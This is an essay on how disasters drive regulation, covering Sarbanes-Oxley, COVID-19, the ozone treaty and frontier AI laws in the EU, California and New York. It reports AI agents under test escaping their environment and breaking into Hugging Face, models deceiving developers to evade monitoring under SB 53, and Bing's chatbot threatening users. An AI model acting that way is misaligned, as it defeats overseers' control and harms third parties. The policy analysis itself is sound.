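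In the first seven months of 2002, 77% of the business stories on the main American evening news programmes were about corporate scandals, compared with 11% a year before. Phil Gramm, the leading Republican on the Senate committee, thought the bill had serious flaws but voted for it anyway, explaining that "it's hard to argue logic in a feeding frenzy". The Senate's 99 to 0 vote is therefore weak evidence that senators thought the Act was well designed.

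Probability neglect is a different problem. *Probability Neglect* (Sunstein 2002) argues that when a risk arouses strong emotion, people concentrate on how bad the outcome would be and largely ignore how unlikely it is. *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser 2009) describes an experiment on arsenic in drinking water. When the resulting cancer was described vividly, people would pay about as much to remove a risk as to remove one ten times larger. Probability neglect helps to explain the spending on air marshals better than it explains Sarbanes-Oxley, because investors in 2002 had already lost a great deal of money.

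The same habits of mind can also make people too relaxed. If people can't remember an example of a disaster, they tend to ignore the risk altogether. In *Worst-Case Scenarios*, Sunstein suggests using vivid cases to correct this. An alarmed public might spend too much on a hazard it had spent nothing on the year before, and still be closer to the right amount.

Politicians' incentives probably matter at least as much. The political scientist Kent Weaver argued in 1986 that politicians often care more about avoiding blame than about earning credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. With midterm elections due in November 2002, Republicans feared that Democrats would call them soft on corporate crime. The Business Roundtable, which represents large companies, supported the Senate bill, while the Chamber of Commerce, with its many small members, opposed it. Republicans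 therefore had little to gain by resisting the bill. Legislators who want to avoid blame need to vote for a strict law, whether or not it will work.

Blame also encourages legislators to regulate the last accident, because voters will ask about it. Sarbanes-Oxley was a response to false accounts and did little to stop banks from taking on the mortgage risks that brought on the crisis of 2008. Congress responded to that crisis with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The law review article *Dodd-Frank* (2013) describes the act as more an intricate reaction to the last crisis than a concise repair of basic flaws. But the same fault sometimes recurs. A relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse eighteen months before one did at Three Mile Island, and a rule aimed narrowly at that fault might have prevented the later accident.

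### Four remedies and what they cost

Romano recommends sunset clauses for emergency laws on financial markets, so that legislators have to look again once they are calmer. The PATRIOT Act's expiry dates forced votes, though for years those votes involved little real review. Renewals take up legislators' time, and companies may put off buying expensive systems to comply with a law that could soon lapse. If Coffee is right, the renewal vote will also come when the industry is strong again and the public has stopped paying attention.

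Rare hazards make this worse. If a type of accident happens once in thirty years on average, a five-year sunset clause would run out before the next accident about 85% of the time, even if the rule did nothing. Opponents could point to five quiet years and say the rule was unnecessary, and supporters would have little evidence against them. Sunset clauses suit accounting rules, whose effects show up within a few years, much better than rules against catastrophes.

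Romano suggests a mandatory review as a variant of the sunset clause. The agency in charge could review the law after three or four years and report on the academic research, and the law would still lapse unless renewed. Romano doubts that an agency would recommend giving up its new powers, and thinks an outside committee would be more objective. A milder option is to keep the law in force but require an evaluation by a fixed date. Congress can then ignore the findings, however, and Romano (2008), in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act at a Crossroads*, points out that the American system gives many people a chance to block a repeal. A review also needs good data. Legislators can give reviewers a comparison by introducing a rule at different times for different companies, but some companies then go without the rule for longer.

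Congress can delegate rule-making by setting a goal and letting an agency work out the details. This allowed regulators to cut the costs of Section 404 in 2007 without waiting for a new law, though those costs were high partly because regulators had written a demanding standard. Agencies can also be rigid. When companies asked the SEC to overlook trivial payments to audit committee members, it refused, although the Act allowed it to make exceptions.

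Delegation also moves the debate from Congress, where the public may be watching, to technical proceedings that mostly lobbyists attend. Dodd-Frank called for nearly 400 rules, and agencies missed many of their deadlines. Romano, in *Dodd-Frank's Regulatory Morass*, attributes the law's costly implementation to its political origins.

Kuran and Sunstein want to protect civil servants from sudden public demands for new rules. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005), in *Fear of Democracy*, object on democratic grounds to Sunstein's later proposals to leave more of these decisions to experts. They argue that people's views about risk partly express their values, so handing the decisions to experts also takes away some of the public's say over values. Delegation is also quick only if a capable agency already exists, as the NRC did in 1979.

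**Independent investigation before legislation** most directly answers the complaint that Congress does not understand what went wrong, but it is also the remedy most likely to let the policy window close. The Kemeny Commission had six months. A similar commission appointed when Enron went bankrupt would have reported in early June 2002, just as senators were losing interest. Supporters could not have known that the WorldCom scandal was about to revive the bill. Romano accepts that asking Congress to do nothing during a financial crisis is unrealistic.

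*Policy Shock* looks at permanent investigators as a way to save some of that time. The National Transportation Safety Board, for example, investigates American plane crashes but does not regulate airlines, so it has less reason to defend the existing rules. It also already has staff and legal powers when a crash happens. But a permanent board costs money even in years without a disaster, and a difficult investigation can still take a year or more. Legislators could pass a narrow law at once and leave the expensive design choices until the investigators report. Supporters of the later law would then have to win votes without a fresh disaster to help them.

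## COVID-19 and other disasters that changed little

Accounts of disaster-driven regulation tend to focus on disasters that led to laws, such as the *Exxon Valdez* spill and the September 11 attacks, which makes a new law look like the normal result. COVID-19 is the most important counterexample. Governments spent trillions of dollars responding to it but made comparatively few lasting changes to prevent another pandemic.

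Researchers usually measure COVID-19's death toll in excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected from earlier years. This includes people who died of the virus without being tested and people who died of other causes because hospitals were full. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimated 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. Estimates for the whole pandemic vary widely, from about 15 million to 35 million, because many countries do not keep complete death records. Even the lowest estimate is about 5,000 times the death toll of September 11.

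### Emergency spending and lasting prevention

The first American emergency law on COVID-19 was enacted two days after a House member introduced it on 4 March 2020, and provided $8.3 billion for the health response. Three weeks later the CARES Act provided $2 trillion, much of it to support people and businesses. DeLeo and colleagues counted eleven federal COVID-19 laws enacted by the end of that September. The laws paid for things like tests, sick leave and business loans, or relaxed the rules of existing programmes. None of them changed policies or institutions to prevent a similar crisis.

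Congress did learn from experience with loans during those months. Small businesses complained that a rescue programme limited how much of a loan they could spend on overheads instead of wages, and Congress loosened the limit in June.

The count stops in the middle of the pandemic, so it cannot show what Congress did with hindsight. The later American record is better, but still thin compared with the damage:

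- Funding fell far short of the plans. In September 2021 the White House proposed spending about $65 billion over seven to ten years to prepare for future pandemics, roughly 3% of the cost of the CARES Act. Congress never provided anything close to that. It did pass a preparedness law in December 2022, which created a White House office for pandemics.
- Surveillance improved. In September 2020 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) started a national system for testing wastewater, which can reveal that a virus is spreading before many people seek tests. It helps officials respond to an outbreak earlier but does not prevent one.
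- Indoor air got advice and a voluntary standard. In 2023 the CDC recommended at least five changes of air an hour in occupied buildings, and an engineering society published a standard for reducing airborne infection. Neither one obliged building owners to do anything.
- Laboratory rules changed twice. In May 2024 the White House issued stricter rules for federally funded research that could make pathogens more dangerous. A year later President Donald Trump ordered officials to revise or replace them, and to suspend funding for the riskiest experiments in the meantime.

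### The Pandemic Agreement

A far smaller outbreak had changed international rules more quickly. SARS, a disease caused by a related virus, killed more than 770 people between 2002 and 2004. In 2005 the WHO's members revised the International Health Regulations, the binding rules under which countries report outbreaks. They had started work on the revision in the 1990s, and SARS sped it up. They amended the regulations again in 2024, after COVID-19.

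Governments also wanted a new treaty with broader commitments, and in December 2021 they agreed to negotiate one. They adopted the Pandemic Agreement by consensus on 20 May 2025, according to the WHO's *Seventy-eighth World Health Assembly* (2025). The United States had left the negotiations that January, when Trump ordered its withdrawal from the WHO. The agreement gives the WHO no power to force a country to comply.

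The agreement was still not in force in late 2026 because governments had adopted it without its most contentious part, an annex on "pathogen access and benefit-sharing". The annex would set out how countries share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens, and what they get in return when companies use these to make vaccines, tests and drugs. Countries cannot sign the agreement until the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of the WHO's members, adopts the annex. Sixty countries must then ratify the agreement for it to take effect, according to CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*.

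Negotiators missed their first deadline, the May 2026 assembly, and the assembly gave them another year. Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan (2026) reported in *WHA79* that developing countries wanted companies to sign binding contracts when they receive a pathogen or its genetic sequence. African governments proposed a system in which samples and data stay with the country or region they came from. To use them, a manufacturer would sign one agreement with that country or region and another with the WHO on sharing the benefits. Cullinan (2026) described an opposing view in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, that companies may be able to get the genetic sequences anyway. Pakistan replied that finding a sequence somewhere is not the same as having timely and lawful access to it.

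In September one of the agreement's original negotiators warned about the effects of further delay, in Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026). After two weeks of meetings in November, the Brazilian co-chair reported considerable progress on access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). Governments now aim to have the annex ready for the May 2027 assembly, according to the WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). If they succeed, the process will have taken almost five and a half years from the decision to negotiate, whereas the two Chernobyl conventions took five months. The agreement will then still have to be ratified.

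The difference lies more in the content of the agreements than in the institutions, since the WHO had many of the advantages that the IAEA had in 1986. The Chernobyl conventions required governments to share information, which required little sacrifice, while the pandemic annex would decide who gets scarce and valuable products in an emergency. COVID-19 created demand for a treaty, but it also made that bargain harder to strike. Rich countries bought up much of the early vaccine supply, so poorer countries have good reason to want a contract rather than a promise, and this distrust has held up the treaty.

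### Why so much harm led to so little prevention

COVID-19 led to little change despite the attention it received. DeLeo and colleagues compared the effects of several diseases over 103 quarters from 1995 to 2020 and found that COVID-19 had by far the largest effect on *New York Times* coverage and on the number of entries in the *Congressional Record*.

In the first year, Congress worked on little besides relief. Members worked from home between March and June 2020, and their three rounds of votes in that time dealt only with COVID-19 bills. DeLeo and colleagues suggest that remote work also gave members fewer chances to pick up new ideas from one another. Relief was also politically attractive, since a cheque reaches a voter within weeks. These factors explain 2020 well but the following years less well, because by then Congress had time for other things.

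Fatigue probably mattered more later. After two years of restrictions, many people wanted to stop thinking about the virus. The pandemic also had no clear end, so there was no obvious moment to investigate. Members of Congress proposed a national commission modelled on the 9/11 Commission, but the proposal never became law.

The dispute over where the virus came from made it harder to agree on a remedy. An obvious response would be to regulate the wildlife trade if the virus passed naturally from animals to people, or to change the rules for research if it escaped from a laboratory. Supporters of each theory could dismiss the other side's remedy as irrelevant, and an AI-enabled pandemic might well cause a similar dispute. Uncertainty about the origin is still a poor reason to neglect indoor air quality or mask stockpiles, which would help against a virus from either source.

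Polarisation probably did more damage to those general measures. In the United States, masks, school closures and vaccines became tests of party loyalty. Politicians who had campaigned against restrictions had little reason to vote for a programme that reminded their supporters of the restrictions.

No one can say how much each of these causes contributed, because there was only one pandemic of this size. The preference for relief over prevention is the best documented, at least for 2020. But COVID-19 shows that the size of a disaster is a poor guide to how much prevention will follow. The pandemic did enormous harm but lacked most of the other features of a focusing event, such as suddenness.

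### What a list of famous laws leaves out

One counterexample does not show how often disasters lead to laws, and neither does a list of successes. Suppose a historian finds ten disasters that each led to a major law. The list fits either of these two worlds equally well:

| | Serious disasters | Followed by a major law | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| World B | 200 | 10 | 5% |

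Advocates could reasonably plan around the next disaster if disasters usually led to regulation, but the same plan would almost always fail if only one in 20 did. Historians can't tell which is the case without counting the disasters that changed little. Looking only at the ones that led to regulation is a mistake social scientists call selecting on the outcome. The others are hard to find because few people write books about them. Many more people have heard of the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill than of the *Argo Merchant* spill, and September 11 overshadows the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center.

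Looking only at disasters that led to laws also distorts explanations of why those laws passed. Suppose that nine of the ten disasters on the list produced dramatic pictures, and that in World B, 171 of the 190 other disasters did too. Laws then followed 9 of the 180 disasters with pictures and 1 of the 20 without. Both shares are 5%, so the pictures made no difference, but someone who saw only the list could easily conclude that pictures help to get laws passed.

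Percentages that sound like success rates also need careful reading. One study of the Belgian government's agenda found that about 40% of the large jumps in attention were related to focusing events. The study started from the jumps, and hundreds of other events may have caused none, so the 40% is not the chance that an event causes a jump.

### Earthquakes and hurricanes

Birkland reduced this problem in *After Disaster* by comparing whole categories of disaster in the United States: earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. His main model related the attention an event received to the amount of news coverage, the damage and deaths, how widely people felt the effects, which groups spoke up, and those groups' attitudes towards existing policy. According to the research profile *Thomas A. Birkland*, events with more damage and more news coverage received more attention, but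 the politics after a disaster differed considerably between the four categories.

The contrast is greatest between earthquakes and hurricanes. Birkland (2005), in *The Politics of Natural and Unnatural Hazards*, listed 15 laws and programmes, nearly all Californian, that followed eight earthquakes. Five of the 15 followed the San Fernando earthquake of 1971. Birkland found only one hurricane, Andrew in 1992, with as much influence on state policy. Andrew exposed shoddy construction and poor enforcement of building codes in Florida. The state then strengthened its codes and set up a fund to help cover insurers' losses.

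The lecture gives these reasons for the difference:

| | Earthquakes | Hurricanes |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists | A large community that pressed for a national programme | A small community with less influence |
| Warning | None, so people dread them more | Enough to prepare or evacuate |
| Location | Several large events in one place | Fewer events, with scattered effects |
| Ability to apply lessons | High | Lower |
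| Main remedy | Engineering | Limits on land use, which are unpopular |

The specialists did much of their work between disasters. After San Francisco's 1906 earthquake, local boosters played down the danger, but scientists founded a society to study earthquakes. They and the engineers who later joined them had proposals ready when earthquakes brought down buildings in 1933 and 1971. In 1977 Congress created a national programme to reduce earthquake losses, but it didn't create a similar one for wind damage until 2004.

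Birkland also looked at what witnesses discussed in Congress. At hearings on a particular earthquake, they talked mostly about disaster relief, while at other earthquake hearings they talked mostly about the national programme. Hurricane witnesses talked about relief at both kinds of hearing. A recent disaster therefore shifted even the earthquake witnesses' attention to relief, much as COVID-19 shifted Congress's.

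This comparison is limited because the list of earthquake laws starts from laws and works back to earthquakes, so it leaves out any earthquakes that led to no laws. The two hazards also differ in at least five ways, and California differs from Florida in many others, so it is hard to say which difference mattered most. COVID-19 raises a further doubt about the list of reasons, because it changed little even though there was already a large community of pandemic specialists and some of the best remedies, such as cleaner indoor air, are a matter of engineering.

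### Which disasters reach the top table

*Upsetting the agenda* (Alexandrova, 2015) came closer to a proper count by starting from events instead of responses. It took disasters and attacks outside the European Union and checked which ones appeared in the official meeting records of the European Council, the regular summit of the EU's national leaders. The data cover 1975 to 2012, though some measures begin only in the late 1980s.

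Leaders have far more events to choose from than they can discuss. In the 2000s, the world had an average of 16 earthquakes a year of magnitude 7 or above, and more than 1,700 terrorist attacks a year that killed or injured someone. Alexandrova found that an event was more likely to reach the agenda if people had caused it, if it killed more people, or if it happened near the EU, and less likely if other events competed for attention. Once an event was on the agenda, the death toll no longer affected how much attention it got, but leaders gave more attention to events in neighbouring countries and in countries that traded more with the EU.

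The Council responded unevenly to similar events. It issued a declaration on the Iranian earthquake of June 1990 but did not mention the Haitian earthquake of January 2010, which affected more than five times as many people. Its next summit after the Haitian earthquake dealt only with the Greek debt crisis. It condemned the seizure of a Moscow theatre in 2002 but recorded nothing about the attack on a school in Beslan two years later.

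However, the EU sometimes acted on disasters that the summit did not mention. Its foreign ministers, for example, held an emergency meeting about Haiti and promised help. Declaring sympathy is also much less than passing a law. Alexandrova's results can help estimate what gets a foreign disaster onto a crowded agenda, but not how often a disaster leads to regulation, at home or abroad.

### Case studies and tired audiences

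Petridou and colleagues studied what policy entrepreneurs do during three fast-burning crises and three creeping ones, and whether they acted in advance or merely reacted. The six detailed cases are useful for finding out how policy entrepreneurs work, and the researchers used them to generate hypotheses for others to test. But the researchers did not draw the cases at random, so they cannot be used to estimate how often entrepreneurs succeed.

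Their review of earlier work includes an example of a crisis changing policy in an unexpected area. COVID-19 forced health agencies in one country to coordinate more closely, and policy entrepreneurs used this to introduce new treatment services for people with drug addiction. Anyone counting the pandemic's effects on policy would have to decide whether to include this reform, which was real but did nothing to prevent another pandemic.

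Disasters may also be losing some of their power to hold attention. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* (2026) argues that the flood of information and misinformation around COVID-19, together with political polarisation, has weakened the effect of both later events and the stories advocates tell about them. The researchers used Google Trends to track public interest in 18 hurricanes for a year each: six before the pandemic, six during it and six after. Searches about hurricanes fell significantly during the pandemic and stayed lower afterwards.

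The drop fits the idea of numbing, but other explanations fit too. Six storms per period is a small sample, and one exceptional hurricane could shift a period's average. Google Trends measures a topic's share of all searches, so a surge in searches about the virus would lower the share for hurricanes even if just as many people looked them up. That cannot easily explain the lower interest after the pandemic, but people may also have started getting their news elsewhere. Searching is only a rough sign of concern, and the paper did not test whether fewer searches meant fewer new rules.

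If numbing is real, a long series of small AI incidents could lead people to ignore the next one instead of gradually building support for regulation. Repeated incidents can also build support, however. Earlier research found that experience with a problem can accumulate until a policy window opens, and repeated oil spills helped keep the Oil Pollution Act moving through Congress. Which effect is stronger may depend on whether the incidents have something obvious in common, such as a single missing rule.

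None of these studies estimates the chance that a serious disaster will lead to a law that reduces the danger. To do that, researchers would have to define a serious disaster before looking at any results, list every event that fits the definition, and follow each one for several years. They would also need to know how often governments pass such laws without a disaster, to avoid crediting disasters with laws that would have passed anyway.

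## Rules made before any disaster: the ozone treaty and the first frontier AI laws

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, a treaty limiting chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is the best-known case of governments regulating a severe danger without waiting for mass deaths. The European Union, California and New York have since adopted rules on frontier AI without a prior AI catastrophe. These cases make it doubtful that regulation requires a disaster. However, a sudden shock played a part in most of them, and the American AI laws were cut back considerably before they were enacted.

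### The ozone layer, 1974 to 1987

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could damage the ozone layer, though nobody had yet measured any damage. CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground, so they last long enough to drift into the upper atmosphere. There, ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine, and one chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. Ozone absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

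A few governments acted on the prediction alone. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, and Canada, Norway and Sweden also restricted them. Spray cans were easy to regulate because other propellants were cheap. The chemical industry lobbied against wider limits for about a decade.

In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and to sharing information. It set no limits on CFCs, but governments agreed to keep working towards a protocol that would limit them, and hoped to adopt it in 1987. Two months later British scientists reported that the springtime ozone layer over their Antarctic station was about a third thinner than in earlier decades, a loss now known as the "ozone hole".

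The discovery was a shock, and it meets most of Birkland's definition of a focusing event. It was sudden and rare, it revealed the possibility of greater harm, and satellite images gave newspapers something to print. But it had no identifiable victims, and hardly anyone lives under the hole. Scientists had not even established what caused it when governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. Uncertainty about the origin of COVID-19 held up agreement on a remedy, but uncertainty about the hole did not, probably because so much was already in place:

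- The UN Environment Programme had run the earlier talks, so nobody had to set up a new forum.
- Substitutes were on the way. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, said in 1986 that it could have them on the market in about five years if regulation created the demand. It came out in favour of international limits the same year.
- Trade rules made it costly to stay out. Members could not buy CFCs from countries that had not joined, or sell to them after a few years.
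- The limits could be tightened. The first version only required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. A two-thirds majority could then vote for deeper cuts that bound every member, without a new round of ratification.

The treaty also had more political support than might have been expected. President Ronald Reagan's administration generally disliked regulation, but Secretary of State George Shultz found the science convincing and supported a strong treaty. Mostafa Tolba, who ran the UN Environment Programme, brokered compromises between governments. In 1990 the treaty's members agreed to phase out CFCs completely and set up a fund to help poorer countries pay for it. The world has since phased out about 98% of ozone-depleting substances relative to 1990 levels.

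Governments would probably have agreed on some kind of protocol without the ozone hole, since they had set their timetable before they heard about it. But it might well have been weaker or later, because the industry had held off wider limits for years. The case is good evidence that a shock without victims can be enough to produce a treaty when the preparation is done. It is weaker evidence that no shock is needed, and the spray-can bans of the 1970s are a better example of that.

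A few large companies make most frontier AI, just as a few made most CFCs. But DuPont could expect to sell the replacement for the CFCs it was giving up, while an AI company that agreed not to build its most capable models would have no obvious substitute to sell.

### ChatGPT and the EU AI Act

Before 2022, alarming events had little influence on American AI policy. *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023) analysed 63 federal AI policy documents from 2016 to 2020. The great majority of the events and statistics cited in those documents were about economic gains or competition with other countries, and very few were about social or ethical harm.

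OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 drew more attention to the subject. The chatbot gained 100 million users in about two months. Thousands of researchers signed open letters about AI risks, and several governments set up institutes to test AI models. But at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, governments signed only a non-binding declaration.

The EU AI Act is the clearest case of ChatGPT affecting a binding law. The European Commission's draft of April 2021 regulated AI mainly by its use, such as hiring or policing, and had no separate duties for general-purpose models. The European Parliament added such duties in 2023. National governments had been discussing general-purpose AI since 2021, but ChatGPT probably explains why the issue became central to the negotiations. The attention to ChatGPT also gave governments a reason to protect their own AI companies. In November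 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed voluntary codes of conduct instead of binding rules for these models.

The binding rules survived. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The company must test the model, assess and reduce the risks, protect it from theft, and report serious incidents "without undue delay" (ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu, *AI Act Documents*). A Code of Practice published in July 2025 fills in the details. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act.

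The code's definition of a serious incident covers some events that injure no one. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, it includes major cybersecurity breaches, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), as well as deaths and severe harm to health. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives the reporting deadlines as two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

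The duties have applied to newly released models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year, as ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explained. In 2026 the EU postponed some of the Act's other rules but kept this enforcement date, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. So a legislature can attach serious penalties to AI rules without a disaster, though the EU needed three years and a shock halfway through to do it.

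### What companies must report in California and New York

California's first attempt, SB 1047, passed the legislature in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have required safety protocols before training, the ability to shut a model down, and outside audits, and would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a July analysis of the bill that followed, quotes Newsom's agreement in his veto message that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action". But he wanted a solution based more firmly on evidence, and appointed a working group to develop one.

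SB 53 drew on the group's report. The state Senate gave it final approval by 29 votes to 8 on 13 September 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and the law took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models that take more than 10^26 calculations to train. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it.

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human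 oversight; or evaded its developer's or user's control. The threshold is often shortened to "50 deaths or $1 billion", including by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection in September, but that version omits serious injuries.

More importantly, that figure decides which risks a company must plan for. It is not the general test for reporting an incident. Companies must report a "critical safety incident", which can be any of these:

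1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Developers or users lose control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

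Only the second kind depends on the figures of 50 people and $1 billion. A single injury is enough for the first and third, and the fourth requires no harm at all. Some hypothetical cases show where the law applies:

| Event | Reportable under SB 53? |
|---|---|
| An AI agent escapes its operators' control and one person is injured | Yes |
| An agent escapes control and destroys $200 million of data, but nobody is injured | No, unless it also deceived its developer as described above |
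| A thief copies a model's weights, but nobody is injured | No |
| In ordinary use, a model deceives its developer to disable monitoring, without doing any damage | Yes, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk |

The shorthand therefore makes the reporting duty sound narrower than it is. But the duty doesn't cover many serious events that injure nobody, as became clear after the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. Companies have 15 days to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

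New York's RAISE Act now uses the same definitions. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, requires companies to report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has happened. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### What the bills lost

Both laws were stronger as bills.

| | SB 53, summer 2025 drafts | SB 53, enacted | RAISE, as legislators passed it | RAISE, as amended |
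|---|---|---|---|---|
| People killed or seriously injured in a catastrophe | More than 100 | More than 50 | 100 or more | More than 50 |
| Is theft of weights reportable? | Always | Only if it causes death or injury | If it shows a higher risk of catastrophe | Only if it causes death or injury |
| Reporting deadline | 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2030 | None | None | None |
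| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | No | No | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million for repeats | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats |

Lowering the number of casualties that counts as a catastrophe slightly broadened the definition of catastrophic risk, but most of the other changes favoured the companies. The drafts of SB 53 had also made a loss of control reportable if it damaged only property. According to the committee's September analysis, the narrowing was meant to address opponents' concerns.

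The New York legislature's version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), would have required companies to report near misses. These were events in which a model acted without a user's request or its safety controls critically failed, if the event clearly showed a higher risk of catastrophe. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to either replace the bill's whole text with California's or veto it (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, 2026).

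Legislators won back several points, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but New York lawmakers still got* (2025). They kept the 72-hour deadline, and companies must explain in detail how they handle risks, while California requires them to explain only how they "approach" risks. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee the law and can add reporting requirements by regulation. That power could be valuable after an incident, for the same reason that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's existing powers were valuable after Three Mile Island.

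Coffee's account of ordinary politics, in which organised industries usually beat scattered beneficiaries, roughly predicts the weakening of the bills in both states. But bills also lose provisions after disasters, as the oil bill did in 1990, and two states are too few to show how much difference a disaster would have made. Under the laws, a $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to face it.

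### The cost of waiting for evidence

Newsom's veto reflected a wider call for "evidence-based" AI policy, in which governments hold off on major rules until researchers have shown that the harm is real. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that waiting can make the evidence harder to get. Companies hold much of the information and have reasons to keep it private. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Requiring evidence of past harm also favours action on familiar dangers over unprecedented ones. The space shuttle *Challenger* completed nine flights before it was destroyed during launch, and that record encouraged engineers to neglect warnings.

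They also point out that tobacco and fossil-fuel interests called for more research to delay regulation. This is a reason to be suspicious when a regulated industry makes this argument, but it does not show that the argument is wrong. Other feared hazards, unlike tobacco, have turned out to be minor.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive, while requiring a nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that a lack of evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such measures, including model registration, independent risk assessments, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. By their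 count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine and the United States only one, a government AI institute.

SB 53 then enacted several of these measures in California, including incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* says the law starts with transparency to build an evidence base for later regulation. Of the changes, the narrower definition of an incident may do the most damage to that aim. Near misses like the one at Davis-Besse are valuable because other operators can learn from them before a serious accident. SB 53 mostly requires reports only after an injury, so it will miss the AI equivalents, apart from those in which a model deceives its developer.

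Casper and colleagues are less convincing on cost. They call the downside of some extra paperwork practically negligible, but Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, on internal controls, was also a process rule and proved expensive. Process rules are usually cheaper than bans, but someone still has to check their cost, and they can reduce the risk only if somebody acts on the reports. The Montreal Protocol went further and restricted the dangerous product itself, which no frontier AI law in Europe or America had done by the end of 2025.

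### Would politicians act to save themselves?

Some people who want governments to stop dangerous AI development think comparisons with oil spills and terrorist attacks are misleading. Politicians could wait for those disasters before acting because their own lives were rarely at stake. A single AI catastrophe, however, could kill everyone, including the people in power, and there might not be a smaller one first. On this view, politicians who understood that would treat AI much as they treat a possible war with a rival power, and would not need a disaster to make them act. The main obstacle is that many of them have not paid attention or do not understand the danger, and campaigners can do something about both. Job losses might also create support for restrictions without any accident.

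Supporters of this argument cite nuclear weapons, which governments took seriously before anyone had detonated one. But those governments responded first by racing to build them. After the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union both professed to want nuclear disarmament but could not agree on how to do it. Leaders feared for their own survival, yet the two countries did not agree on a direct hotline and a partial nuclear test ban until 1963, within a year of a frightening near miss, the Cuban Missile Crisis.

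COVID-19 also fits the argument poorly. In 2020 it put Boris Johnson in intensive care and Donald Trump in hospital, yet governments still did little to prevent the next pandemic. This is only a partial test, because the virus was far less deadly than the AI catastrophe in the argument.

One objection is that the argument relies too much on logic. Many people's beliefs about danger are emotional and change when they experience something visceral, which a forecast seldom provides. Someone can accept that AI might kill them and still not feel any urgency. The person raising this objection thinks a vivid but realistic scenario, in a film or even a video game, might have some of the same effect as a disaster without anyone dying. *The China Syndrome* might have tested this, but the accident at Three Mile Island followed so soon that nobody can tell what the film would have achieved alone.

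## The 2026 Hugging Face incident and the dispute over what it showed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts over a million AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI model that works through a long task without a person directing each step. Nobody had told the agents to attack another company. They did little lasting damage. People have argued ever since whether the break-in showed that AI models are becoming hard to control or that OpenAI ran its tests carelessly.

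### From a test to a break-in

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well models can attack software. An agent has to use a specified weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden string of text, called a flag. For the test, OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards that its public products have, to find out the most the models could do. It intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and some tasks may have no solution.

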